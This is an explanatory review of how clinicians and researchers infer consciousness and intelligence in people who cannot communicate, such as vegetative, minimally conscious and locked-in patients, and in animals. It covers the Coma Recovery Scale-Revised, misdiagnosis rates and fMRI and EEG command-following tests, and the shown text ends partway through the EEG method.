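# Inferring Intelligence and Consciousness in Minds That Cannot Communicate: Patients and Animals

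## Why a mind is hard to detect without speech or movement

Consciousness here means having any experience at all, which a stone does not have. People mostly learn about one another's experience by talking. Some people with severe brain injuries or near-total paralysis cannot talk, gesture or press a button, and no animal can describe what it feels. Neurologists, psychologists and philosophers therefore look for other evidence, such as small movements, brain activity in response to an instruction, electrical responses to sounds or magnetic pulses, and how animals learn and choose. This evidence bears on two easily confused questions. The first is what a mind can understand, remember and decide, which is a question about intelligence or, more broadly, cognition. The second is whether the mind has any experience.

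Two patients can look equally unresponsive when only one of them is conscious. *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* (Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues, 2018) describes a man who suffered a severe brain injury in a car accident in 1992. Six weeks later a nurse reported that he had moved his right hand when asked. The diagnosis did not change, and after nine months his doctors concluded that he was permanently in a vegetative state, awake but unaware. He went to a nursing home, where he received no physiotherapy or speech therapy. Twenty years after the accident, his roommate's family suspected that he was conscious, which led to a new examination in Liège that showed he was conscious and severely paralysed. The examiners tested him seven times over one week. He followed simple commands every time, and in two consecutive sessions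 he answered yes-no questions accurately, most successfully by fixing his eyes on YES and NO cards placed one above the other. A scan showed that his brain's overall energy use was 99.6 percent of the healthy level, and the main damage was in the brainstem.

The other patient's diagnosis of vegetative state is correct, as far as anyone can tell. She also opens her eyes, yawns, and sleeps and wakes. She may grimace or cry, which many neurologists attribute to reflexes below the cortex (Hawkins, 2026, *Can she hear me?*). For two decades, the people around the man in the nursing home thought he was in the same state. Careful examination could distinguish him from a patient like her only because he could still move a little, and without that movement, seven examinations would have found no difference.

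### Inference to other minds

Nobody observes another person's experience, and the question of how we can still know about it is called the problem of other minds. A common answer is inference to the best explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* applies to humans. Other people describe their experiences in fine detail, and their faces and gestures mostly agree with their words. The hypothesis that they have experiences broadly like one's own explains this pattern much better than the hypothesis that they feel nothing. In *Covert consciousness*, Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues (2025) add that someone who believes that he alone is conscious needs one law to connect his own brain with experience and a different law for everybody else's very similar brain, which is extremely unlikely.

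Inferring the presence of a mind depends heavily on speech. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux regards verbal report as the gold standard of evidence about consciousness and distrusts what he calls "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates". Without verbal report, researchers have to rely on weaker signs, whose presence suggests consciousness but whose absence doesn't rule it out. For this reason, Farisco, Pennartz and colleagues (2022) prefer the word "indicator" to "criterion" in *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*.

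Any such sign is also hard to check. A doctor can compare a quick test for an infection with a slower, better laboratory test. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that consciousness research has no equivalent of the laboratory test, because there is no independent way to tell whether an unresponsive patient is conscious.

One way to justify a new test for consciousness is to argue that it is a variant of an accepted one. If squeezing a hand on request is evidence of consciousness, imagining a movement on request should be too. This argument takes the accepted test for granted, and it doesn't support using the new test outside the population in which people accept the old one. Researchers could also derive a test from a theory of consciousness, but at least 22 theories have serious defenders, and a theory itself needs tests to support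 it, so the reasoning may be circular. Bayne and colleagues favour gradual mutual correction, as happened with the thermometer. People built the first thermometers to agree roughly with their own sense of hot and cold, and later trusted the instruments enough to correct that sense. Similarly, tests that agree with each other in people who can report their experiences would gain credibility, and researchers would then use them on people who report less well. This approach assumes that conscious states share an underlying nature, as hot things do, which could turn out to be false.

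### Wakefulness, cognition and experience

"Conscious" sometimes just means awake. Wakefulness is fairly easy to observe from open eyes and a daily cycle of sleep and waking, but it isn't a reliable sign of experience. *Improving the clinical assessment of consciousness*, a review for clinicians, gives two examples: people have experiences in dreaming sleep, and a person can be awake without awareness during certain epileptic seizures.

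Cognition can also occur without conscious experience. In blindsight, a rare condition, people with damage to the visual cortex reach for objects or fix their eyes on them while denying that they see anything. Their brains evidently use the visual information. Showing that a brain has processed a sound or a picture therefore does not prove that the person consciously heard or saw it.

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block drew a finer distinction, between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Information is *access conscious* when it is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience itself, which Thomas Nagel was asking about in 1974 when he asked what it is like to be a bat. The two have separate definitions, but access may still be evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to fever and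 influenza, which can each occur without the other, though a fever is still a reason to suspect influenza. The strength of the evidence depends on how closely access and experience are linked, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

These distinctions show how far each kind of test falls short of its target. In Scientific American's *How to Detect Consciousness in People, Animals and Maybe Even AI*, the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini compares assessing unresponsive people to peeling an onion. The outermost layer is behaviour. Beneath it are brain responses to commands, then brain responses to stimuli that require no action, and finally properties of the brain's own activity.

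- Following a command, by hand or in imagination, measures hearing, comprehension of language, short-term memory and willingness to cooperate. Because the heard sentence guides a deliberate act, it is also good evidence of access. Experience is one more step of inference away.
- A brain response to speech or to an unexpected sound measures how the brain processes what reaches the ear. The step to experience is longer, since some such processing goes on without awareness.
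- The complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse measures no cognition at all. Its link to experience rests on finding high values in people who are awake or dreaming and low values in deep sleep and anaesthesia.
- An animal's avoidance of a place where it was hurt measures learning and preference. That the animal felt pain is an inference from these.

Phenomenal consciousness is always inferred. For that reason, Bayne and colleagues hold that a test for consciousness should not aim primarily at intelligence, although it may use a cognitive ability as a means of detection. The man examined in Liège, for example, knew his own name and his roommate's but could not give his age, the season or the date. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues suggest that twenty years without a calendar might explain these gaps. The gaps count against him in a test of orientation but do not weaken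 the case that he was conscious.

### The clinical states

Neurologists classify patients by how awake they are and how they behave at the bedside. A patient in a *coma* keeps their eyes closed however they are stimulated and shows at most reflexes. Most patients open their eyes within about two weeks of the injury (McDonough, 2026, *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma*). Those who still do nothing purposeful are in a *vegetative state*. Bryan Jennett and Fred Plum chose that name in 1972 because the vegetative nervous system, which regulates the internal organs, keeps working. Many clinicians now prefer "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome", which Steven Laureys and colleagues proposed to avoid the association with vegetables (*Across the consciousness continuum*).

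The *minimally conscious state* (MCS), which Joseph Giacino and colleagues defined in 2002, covers patients who show inconsistent but definite signs of awareness. In MCS "minus", the signs do not involve language, such as eyes following a moving object or a hand going to the spot that hurts. In MCS "plus", the patient sometimes obeys a command or says an intelligible word. Patients leave the category when they answer yes-no questions accurately or use everyday objects properly on two consecutive assessments.

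*Locked-in syndrome*, by contrast, is a disorder of movement in a conscious person. It typically results from damage to the front of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, where the motor pathways run from the cortex to the face and body. The systems that keep the brain awake lie further back, and the centres for vertical eye movement lie higher up, so both often survive. The patient can then communicate by looking up and down or blinking. The man in Liège had damage higher in the brainstem and could move more than patients with the classical form, so his diagnosis was revised to *incomplete* locked-in syndrome. In the *complete locked-in state*, patients lose control of their eyes as well. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, can cause this state.

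| State | Wakefulness | Movement | Presumed awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | Absent | None, or reflexes only | None |
| Vegetative state | Present | Eye opening and reflexes | None |
| MCS minus | Present | Purposeful, without signs of language | Some, fluctuating |
| MCS plus | Present | Follows commands or speaks intelligibly at times | Some, fluctuating, with language |
| Locked-in syndrome | Present | Usually only vertical eye movement and blinking | Full |
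| Complete locked-in state | Present, but hard to observe | No voluntary movement | Full, but the patient cannot confirm it |

The boundaries between states are less clear in practice. Bodien, Busl and colleagues (2025), in *Disorders of consciousness diagnosis, interventions, and prognostication for the intensivist*, report that patients can move between states within minutes, hours or days, and that intensive-care staff often use "coma" to mean a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a range that includes some patients who follow commands.

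For the disorders of consciousness, the last column of the table is an interpretation of the column before it. Wang, Xue and Di (2026) write in *From detection to decision* that a bedside examination assesses whether a patient can *express* consciousness in behaviour. A conscious patient who cannot do this gets the same label as one who is not conscious, and studies have found misdiagnosis rates approaching 40 percent.

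### Hidden consciousness and what to call it

Some patients who never follow commands by moving do follow them mentally. When asked to imagine playing tennis, they produce brain activity like that of a healthy person imagining it. This is called *cognitive motor dissociation* (CMD), and Bodien and colleagues estimate that it occurs in roughly 15 to 25 percent of patients who do not follow commands at the bedside. CMD is one ground for concluding that a patient has *covert consciousness*, meaning that the patient is conscious but shows no behavioural sign of it. Another ground is a highly complex brain response to a magnetic pulse.

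Aubinet and colleagues proposed in 2025 that clinicians use "covert consciousness" as the general label. Their reasons come largely from meetings with families, who want to know whether the patient is conscious and get little help from abbreviations. They also object to names such as "non-behavioural MCS", which imply minimal consciousness when the tests have shown only minimal behaviour. Clinicians could add "possible" or "probable" and name the technique they used. The label would apply only to patients who show no behavioural sign of consciousness, that is, to some of those in a coma or vegetative state. It therefore only partly overlaps with CMD. A patient in MCS minus who follows commands in the scanner has CMD but falls outside the proposed label, because the bedside signs already count as evidence of consciousness. A patient in a vegetative state with a complex response to the magnetic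 pulse and no command following fits the label but does not have CMD.

Specialists surveyed for *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) favoured a different term, "covert awareness". The researchers found 25 different labels in the literature and put the main candidates to 96 experts, 75 of whom completed both rounds. In the final round, 83 percent agreed with "covert awareness" and 66 percent with "covert consciousness"; the threshold for consensus was 75 percent. The preference for "awareness" over "consciousness" fell short of consensus when American and European respondents were considered separately. The experts voted in the spring of 2024, before Aubinet and colleagues had published their argument. The panel also approved a substantively different definition, which requires that the patient be able to follow commands or communicate through brain activity,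 and so excludes patients for whom the only evidence is brain complexity.

"Cognitive motor dissociation" (CMD) describes a mismatch between two observations, while "covert consciousness" describes what the clinician concludes from them. Wang and colleagues stress that CMD is not direct evidence of subjective experience, though it does show that a lack of behavioural evidence cannot be equated with a lack of consciousness. Lionel Naccache had raised a similar worry about the older term "minimally conscious state" when he suggested renaming it the "cortically mediated state". Bayne, Hohwy and Owen replied to his proposal in *Response to 'Minimally conscious state or cortically mediated state?'* (2018). The plainer term is probably better for families, provided that the doctor also explains which test it is based on and how sure anyone can be.

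### Brain recordings and their errors

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the brain's blood supply. When nerve cells in a region are more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the cells use. Oxygen alters the magnetic properties of blood, so the scanner detects a small change, which peaks around five seconds after the activity. The method can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but it is slow and indirect. Researchers usually compare periods of a task, such as half a minute of imagined tennis, with periods of rest. The patient has to lie still inside a large magnet, which is hard to arrange for someone in intensive care and impossible for people with certain metal implants.

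Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The signal from one nerve cell is far too weak to register there, so the electrodes pick up the combined current of very many cells in the cortex that are active in step, which amounts to some millionths of a volt. EEG follows changes within thousandths of a second, and the equipment fits beside a bed. However, it locates activity poorly because the skull blurs the signal, and blinks or tense muscles easily obscure it. Researchers may look at the strength of particular rhythms. The man in Liège, for example, had activity at 8 to 10 cycles per second, within the range typical of relaxed wakefulness. Researchers may also play a sound many times and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the sound cancels out.

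Any test based on such recordings can miss a conscious person or report an unconscious person as conscious. Its *sensitivity* is the share of conscious people it detects, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of unconscious people it reports as conscious. Researchers often give the specificity instead, which is 100 percent minus the false-positive rate. Suppose that 20 of 100 unresponsive patients are conscious, and that a test has a sensitivity of 40 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Eight conscious patients and four unconscious ones will test positive, so a third of the positive results will be wrong. Of the 88 patients who test negative, 12 will be conscious.

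Nobody knows how many real patients are conscious, because that is what the test is supposed to reveal. Researchers have to estimate the test's sensitivity in people who can show that they are conscious, and its false positive rate in cases where they are confident that consciousness or the mental task is absent. They then have to assume that both rates apply to the patients being tested, which may not be true. Bayne and colleagues stress that specificity depends on the population. They regard command following as highly specific in humans but much less sensitive, since a conscious patient may not hear or understand the command. David Fischer, a neurologist who tells families about such results, says in McDonough's article that current tests can rule in some level of consciousness but cannot completely rule it out.

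### Opposite gaps in patients and animals

An unresponsive patient belongs to a species whose healthy adults are conscious beyond serious doubt. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* frames the open question for such a being as whether it is conscious *now*, not whether it can be conscious at all. Researchers can compare activity in the patient's human brain, however damaged, with recordings from healthy volunteers, but they have no behaviour to observe.

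Unlike patients who cannot move, animals show plenty of behaviour. They forage, learn, protect injuries and choose between options. But they have no language in which to report, and attempts to teach them one have never reached a level of conversation that would settle the matter. Their brains also differ from the human brain, very greatly in the case of an octopus or a bee, so recordings from human volunteers offer no obvious template, and applying a human test to animals requires a separate argument. Even behaviour that looks familiar is open to dispute. LeDoux holds that much of what people call a fear response, in humans as in other mammals, comes from a defensive circuit distinct from the mechanisms of conscious fear.

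*Covert Consciousness* (Curing Coma Campaign Collaborators, 2025) treats the silent patient as one instance of a wider problem, how to judge a mind when behaviour and inner state are not related in the usual way. Some patients recover and can then confirm that they were aware, which an octopus or a bee cannot do. McDonough reports on a man who afterwards vividly recalled conversations held around him when nobody realised he was aware.

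## What movement at the bedside can show

A doctor who diagnoses the vegetative state has usually watched the patient move and judged that none of the movements was purposeful. Joseph Giacino and colleagues published the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R) in 2004 to make that judgement depend less on the observer. This bedside examination has fixed instructions and scoring rules, and is designed to distinguish the vegetative state from the minimally conscious state (MCS). Most recent studies of misdiagnosis use it as their reference.

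### The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised

The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised has six subscales: hearing, vision, movement, mouth and speech, communication, and arousal. For the first minute the examiner only watches, noting which movements the patient makes without being asked. The examiner then chooses commands that the patient is physically able to follow and that call for movements rarely seen in that minute, such as looking at the ceiling or sticking out the tongue. *Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Administration and Scoring Guidelines* (Giacino, Bodien and Chatelle, 2020) requires four trials of each command and counts a response only if it comes within ten seconds. On the hearing subscale, a patient scores 3 points for responding clearly to one command in three of the four trials, and 4 points for responding to two different commands in all four trials of each.

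The minute of watching helps distinguish understanding from coincidence. A patient who opens his mouth spontaneously in three out of ten such ten-second windows would pass at least three of the four trials by chance about 8 percent of the time. If he does so in only one window out of ten, the chance falls below half a percent.

Several items need no language. The examiner holds a mirror a few inches from the patient's face and tilts it slowly, and the eyes must follow it through 45 degrees at least twice. Two other items test the response to pain. Many patients pull a limb away when the examiner presses a pencil into the bed of a nail, which counts as a reflex. If the examiner squeezes a finger and the other hand touches the spot on at least two of four trials, that counts as a sign of awareness. In another item, the examiner waves and asks the patient to wave back, then waves again and tells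 the patient to hold still. A patient who waves anyway has not followed the instruction but still gets credit for an automatic movement, because waving back is a learned habit rather than a reflex.

To test communication, the examiner asks six yes-or-no questions while touching an ear or the nose, such as "Am I touching my ear right now?" The patient must answer all six correctly to be scored as communicating accurately. The correct answer is "yes" for three questions and "no" for the other three, so a patient who always nods gets half of them right, and one who answers at random gets all six right about once in 64 attempts.

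| Subscale (top score) | Reflex, or not counted as awareness | Sign of MCS minus | Sign of MCS plus | Emergence from MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing (4) | Startle; turning towards a sound | – | Following commands | – |
| Vision (5) | Blinking at a threat | Fixing on an object; following a mirror; reaching | Picking out a named object | – |
| Movement (6) | Abnormal posture; pulling away from pain | Touching the painful spot; grasping a ball; automatic movements | – | Using two objects correctly |
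| Mouth and speech (3) | Chewing or clamping; sounds and mouth movements | – | Two intelligible words | – |
| Communication (2) | No response | – | Yes-no signals, right or wrong | Six of six answers right |
| Arousal (3) | Eye opening; attention | – | – | – |

A patient is diagnosed as vegetative only if all the behaviors they show are in the second column. A single item from a later column is enough for a higher diagnosis, so the total out of 23 is a poor guide to diagnosis. A patient who shows only reflexes can score 9, while a patient in MCS whose eyes settle on a bright object, but who does nothing else, may score 4. The examiner also records whether deafness, aphasia (loss of language through brain damage), an injury or a foreign language made a subscale invalid.

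The man whom doctors in Liège found to be conscious after twenty years shows how much can change between sessions. These are three of the seven examinations that Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues carried out in one week:

| Subscale | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Movement | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mouth and speech | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Communication | 0 | 2 | 1 |
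| Arousal | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **16** | **16** |
| **Diagnosis** | MCS plus | Emerged from MCS | MCS plus |

On day 1 he followed a command but gave no yes-no signals. On day 4 he answered all six questions correctly, although it was the only session in which he needed stimulation to keep his eyes open. On day 6 he had the same total score as on day 4 but a lower diagnosis, because he signalled answers but didn't get them all right. An examiner who came only on day 1 or day 6 would have diagnosed him as minimally conscious.

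### How often staff miss signs of awareness

Misdiagnosis was a concern before the scale existed. In *Misdiagnosis of the vegetative state*, Andrews, Murphy and colleagues (1996) reviewed the records of a 20-bed rehabilitation unit for people with profound brain damage and found that 17 of 40 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state had been aware.

*Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2009) is often the source of the figure of about 40 percent in later papers. The researchers studied 103 patients in Belgian hospitals and rehabilitation centres. They counted the staff's diagnosis as vegetative only if the whole team agreed, from physicians to nurses, which was the case for 44 patients. A researcher then examined each patient once with the CRS-R and found signs of awareness in 18 of the 44, or 41 percent.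 The staff disagreed about another 18 patients, 16 of whom showed such signs. The researchers knew the staff's opinion before they began, which may have inclined them to find what the staff had missed, though requiring repeated responses limits that risk.

The 41 percent error rate applies to unstructured observation. Hudson, Seagreaves and Maiga (2026), in *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury*, attribute a similar figure to testing with the Glasgow Coma Scale, but Schnakers and colleagues compared the CRS-R with the team's overall impression. In their sample, errors were more common in chronic patients (14 of 29) than in recently injured patients (4 of 15).

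A single careful examination also misses some conscious patients. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus*, examined 89 patients in China whom clinicians considered vegetative. After one CRS-R assessment, 22 met the criteria for MCS and one had emerged from it. After at least five assessments within a week, 34 (38 percent) were in MCS. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues list a 2017 study in which 22 of 62 patients who seemed vegetative at one assessment showed awareness when assessed five times.

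These studies kept each patient's best result, which raises both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The imaginary patient who opens his mouth in three windows out of ten has an 8 percent chance of passing a single session by luck, and about a 35 percent chance of passing at least one of five independent sessions. Repeating the test is safest when the movement is rare at rest, or when the patient shows the same sign on more than one day.

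In *How often is the diagnosis of the permanent vegetative state incorrect?*, the rehabilitation physician Derick Wade objects that relatives and lawyers often misread the 40 percent figure as meaning that the misdiagnosed patients are fully aware and locked in. He found five clinical studies with 236 supposedly vegetative patients, of whom 80 (34 percent) proved to have some awareness, usually minimal. Many were still recovering from their injuries, so some may have improved between the two diagnoses. Researchers also rarely look for the opposite error, diagnosing a vegetative patient with MCS. Wade adds that patients who recover first pass through confusion and amnesia, which would be strange if they had been lucid all along.

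He also denies that following an object with the eyes is valid evidence of awareness. If he is right, the rate in Schnakers and colleagues' study falls from 41 to 23 percent, because eight of the 18 patients they reclassified qualified through eye movements alone. In Wang and colleagues' study, 26 of the 34 reclassified patients showed a sign on the visual subscale and only four on the hearing subscale, where following commands would have counted. The studies support a high rate of missed signs, but they provide little evidence about intelligence, since most of these patients gave no evidence of understanding a sentence. Cases like the man in Liège do occur, but in far fewer than 40 percent of patients.

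### Why examiners miss them

Staff sometimes notice signs of awareness but misinterpret them. In *Unexpected emergence from the vegetative state*, van Erp, Aben and colleagues (2019) studied four Dutch patients who seemed to have regained consciousness remarkably late. All four patients' files recorded signs of awareness within two months of the injury. One man had repeatedly pulled out his breathing tube, and the other three had followed things with their eyes. Staff had taken these actions for reflexes, and the patients were not formally recognized as conscious until between 8 months and 5.5 years after the injury.

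The same four cases show how many things can suppress a response. One woman was taking an epilepsy drug and rising doses of a sedative. Within weeks of stopping the epilepsy drug, she smiled at the names of people she loved. Fluid had built up in the brain of a young man who had stopped responding. After surgeons drained it, he recovered speech and now walks, eats and drinks without help. Two men knew little or no Dutch, although one also failed to respond when his family gave the instructions in his own language. Responsiveness also fluctuates. At one visit, van Erp and colleagues saw only reflexes in a man who had already removed his own breathing tube.

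A deaf patient fails every spoken command but may still follow a mirror with their eyes. A patient with aphasia may hear a command but not understand it, so the examiner records MCS minus at best, however rich the patient's experience is. Weakness can hide both language and awareness, because the patient understands and tries to respond but makes no visible movement. A patient may also lack the motivation to respond. Wade describes a ventilator-dependent woman with brainstem damage whom a specialist service considered unconscious. She "woke up" on an antidepressant and proved to have full mental capacity.

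The examiner's choice of stimulus also affects the outcome. *Mindsight*, a review of diagnostic methods, explains that patients follow a mirror more readily than a moving object or person, probably because one's own face captures attention. Patients also turn towards their own name more readily than towards other sounds. Wang and colleagues therefore asked families which objects interested each patient and used those alongside the standard ones. These objects may account for part of the increase they found with repeated testing, so fluctuation may not explain all of it.

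### Recognising locked-in syndrome

The most serious version of the error is mistaking a fully conscious person for an unconscious one. Many people with locked-in syndrome begin in a coma and wake unable to speak or move their limbs. Their arms and legs may stiffen in reflex postures typical of severe brain damage. Early on, their eye movements can be tiny and inconsistent, and they tire quickly. Clinicians often fail to ask for vertical eye movements, which may be the only ones left (*Locked–in Syndrome in a Nigerian male with Multiple Sclerosis*).

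*Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 44 members of the French locked-in association. In 55 percent of cases, a family member was the first to realise that the patient was conscious, and in 23 percent it was the treating physician. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues cite a lower share for relatives, 33 percent. In the French survey, diagnosis took 78 days on average, and several patients waited more than four years. Some of that delay reflects real coma or drowsiness at the start. The survey leaves out patients whose consciousness nobody ever recognised, so the true average delay is probably longer.

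Philippe Vigand was 32 when a tear in an artery to his brain put him in a coma for two months in 1990. His wife noticed that he blinked in reply to her remarks, but she had trouble convincing the doctors. Then Vigand bit a speech therapist who was testing his gag reflex. The therapist yelled "chameau", French for "camel", and Vigand grinned. The therapist asked him what two plus two was, and he blinked four times. His first sentence on a letter board was "my feet hurt".

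An eye code usually begins with yes and no, such as one blink for yes and two for no, or looking up and looking down. The code uses whichever movement the patient controls best, and everyone around the patient has to use the same one. To let the patient say something unprompted, a partner reads out the alphabet until the patient signals at the right letter, then starts again for the next one. Ordering the letters by how common they are in English, starting with E, T, A and O, means the partner reads 32 letters to spell "hurt" instead of the 67 needed in alphabetical order. The partner can also guess the rest of a word and let the patient confirm it. The journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a whole book this way with his left eyelid. Patients who control their gaze well can use an infrared camera to move a computer cursor with their eyes, so they no longer depend on a partner to start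 a conversation.

### Intelligence in locked-in patients

Once a code works, an examiner can test intelligence separately from consciousness. Gosseries and colleagues noted the lack of systematic studies, but most published case reports showed no significant cognitive impairment when doctors tested the patient a year or more after the stroke. In *Cognitive function in the locked-in syndrome* (2008), a Liège team led by Caroline Schnakers adapted standard tests of memory, attention, reasoning and vocabulary so that ten patients could answer with their eyes. The researchers compared them with healthy people who answered in the same way, so that delays caused by the code would not be mistaken for slow thinking. Patients with damage only to the brainstem performed normally. Deficits appeared in patients who also had damage to the cortex or the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

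This fits the anatomy, since damage confined to the brainstem leaves the cortex intact. But ten patients is a small sample, and those who can complete hours of testing by responding with their eyes are probably among the more able.

### How well outsiders judge a locked-in life

Most locked-in patients who gave usable answers to a survey rated their well-being at zero or above on a scale from −5 to +5, although some clinicians, who have to guess what such a life is like, consider the syndrome worse than the vegetative state, according to *Life with Locked-In Syndrome*. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, invited 168 members of the French locked-in syndrome association to take part. A rating of −5 meant the worst period they had ever had, and +5 meant the best period of their lives before the syndrome. Of the 65 people with usable answers, 47 (72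 percent) gave a rating of zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it.

The sample probably leans towards happier people. Nearly half of those invited did not reply, and those whom the researchers excluded for missing answers had more pain. About half of the sample had recovered some speech, and 70 percent some limb movement. Helpers passed on the answers, so some patients may have wanted to sound content. But even if everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, 47 of the 168 people invited, or 28 percent, still called themselves happy. However, only half of those 47 wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped.

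Happiness also seems fairly durable. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013 for *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015). Nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life.

Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, report that these patients' quality of life is better than caregivers and relatives tend to assume. Bruno and colleagues did not measure the size of this error, because they did not ask outsiders to guess the patients' ratings. Outsiders can also overlook suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those 25 had not told the clinical staff. If people misjudge patients who can spell out sentences, their guesses about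 patients who cannot signal at all deserve little confidence.

### Smaller signs

Aubinet and colleagues suggest checking for a movement that the CRS-R leaves out, which is resistance when the examiner opens the patient's eyelids. In *Resistance to eye opening in patients with disorders of consciousness*, van Ommen and colleagues (2018) tested for this daily in 79 patients and saw it in 19. It was more common in patients with higher levels of consciousness, which suggests that it is at least partly voluntary. Six of the 23 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state resisted. Five of those six had brain activity unusual for that diagnosis, so the resistance may have been a sign of awareness that the standard examination missed.

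People take a shorter or shallower sniff at a bad smell, without needing instructions or language. In *Olfactory sniffing signals consciousness in unresponsive patients with brain injuries*, Arzi and colleagues (2020) held jars that smelled of shampoo, rotten fish or nothing under the noses of 43 patients and measured the airflow through their nostrils. As a group, patients in a minimally conscious state changed their sniffs in response to odours more than vegetative patients did. Every vegetative patient who showed a sniff response later regained signs of consciousness, as did some patients who showed none. Sleeping people also sniff less at bad smells, so the response alone cannot prove that someone is conscious at that moment. It may be better evidence that the brain networks needed for recovery are intact.

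Cameras can pick up movements too small for a doctor to notice. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, filmed the faces of 37 patients in coma after a recent brain injury while a recording told them to open their eyes, stick out their tongue or smile. Software called SeeMe tracked tiny shifts of the skin. It detected eye opening about four days earlier than clinicians did, and in more patients (30 compared with 25). Patients with larger and more frequent responses tended to have better outcomes at discharge. Very small movements are also common at rest, so the result depends on showing that the movements come after the commands and match them. A breathing tube can also hide movements of the mouth.

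All of these methods need a muscle that still responds to the brain. Following a mirror requires the muscles that turn the eyeball, and resisting an examiner who tries to open the eyes requires the ring of muscle around the eyelids. A sniff requires the breathing muscles and a clear path through the nose. A camera can magnify a facial twitch but cannot detect one if the nerve no longer reaches the muscle. Even a change in pupil size, another sign that Aubinet and colleagues mention, depends on muscles in the iris.

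Surgical patients occasionally receive a paralysing drug with too little anaesthetic, and remain conscious but unable to move any voluntary muscle. Gosseries and colleagues report that patients who later described being awake remembered a desperate wish to move or speak as the worst part. No examination of their voluntary movements could have revealed that they were conscious. People in the last stage of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis may remain in this state permanently.

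Researchers have tried to let people answer questions without using their muscles by measuring the pH of their saliva, which changes when they imagine certain foods. In one healthy volunteer described by Gosseries and colleagues, imagining a lemon raised the pH, which stood for "yes", and imagining milk lowered it, which stood for "no".

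## Brain responses to spoken commands

Imagining a movement uses no muscles, but it changes brain activity in ways a scanner can measure. A person who cannot even blink might therefore follow an instruction in a way that others can observe. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in *Science* that a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state had followed an instruction in this way. Most later tests build on their experiment, and the dispute about it applies to all of them.

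### Tennis and a tour of the house

A 23-year-old woman was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe brain injury in a traffic accident, according to the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*. In an fMRI scanner, she heard instructions to imagine either playing tennis or walking from room to room through her house. Each task lasted 30 seconds and ended with a cue to rest.

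The researchers chose these tasks because healthy people can do them while lying still and because they reliably activate different parts of the brain. Imagined tennis activates the supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps plan movements. An imagined tour of the house activates the parahippocampal gyrus, which is involved in navigation, along with parts of the parietal lobe and the premotor cortex. The researchers compared each imagery period with rest and looked for activity that stayed high for the full 30 seconds.

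The woman's brain activity appeared in all the expected regions and was statistically indistinguishable from that of 12 healthy volunteers who had done the same tasks, as Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) report in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*. With a single patient, this means only that no difference was detected, but the match covered four regions and two tasks. A brain that merely reacted to a voice would have responded in the same way to both instructions. Owen and his colleagues concluded that she had understood the instructions, had decided to cooperate and was beyond any doubt conscious.

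### How an EEG version works

Staff can run EEG versions of the test at the bedside. These rely on rhythms of about 10 and 20 cycles per second that the brain areas for movement and touch produce at rest. The rhythms weaken shortly before and during a movement and rebound when it stops (Fló, Fraiman and Sitt, 2025, *Assessing brain-muscle networks during motor imagery to detect covert command-following*). Imagining the movement has the same effect, but smaller.

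The strength of a rhythm is called its *power*. To measure it, researchers cut the recording into short stretches and calculate how much of the signal falls into each band of frequencies. Some teams then compare the power at each electrode after a command with the power at rest. Others use a computer program to search for a difference, as Damian Cruse and colleagues did in a 2011 study whose statistics other researchers later disputed.

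Claassen, Doyle and colleagues (2019) used a program of this kind in *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury*. Over headphones, a recorded voice repeatedly told the patients to keep opening and closing one hand, and then to stop. For the period after each command, the researchers calculated the EEG power at each electrode in four frequency bands, from the slow delta waves to the faster beta waves. With 20 electrodes, for example, this would turn each stretch of EEG into 80 numbers.

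A type of program called a support vector machine then finds the boundary that best separates the "keep moving" lists from the "stop moving" lists. Because the lists contain so many numbers, it can find a boundary even in pure noise. Researchers therefore test the program on parts of the recording that were not used to find the boundary. If it sorts those correctly more often than guessing would, the patient's brain has responded differently to the two commands.

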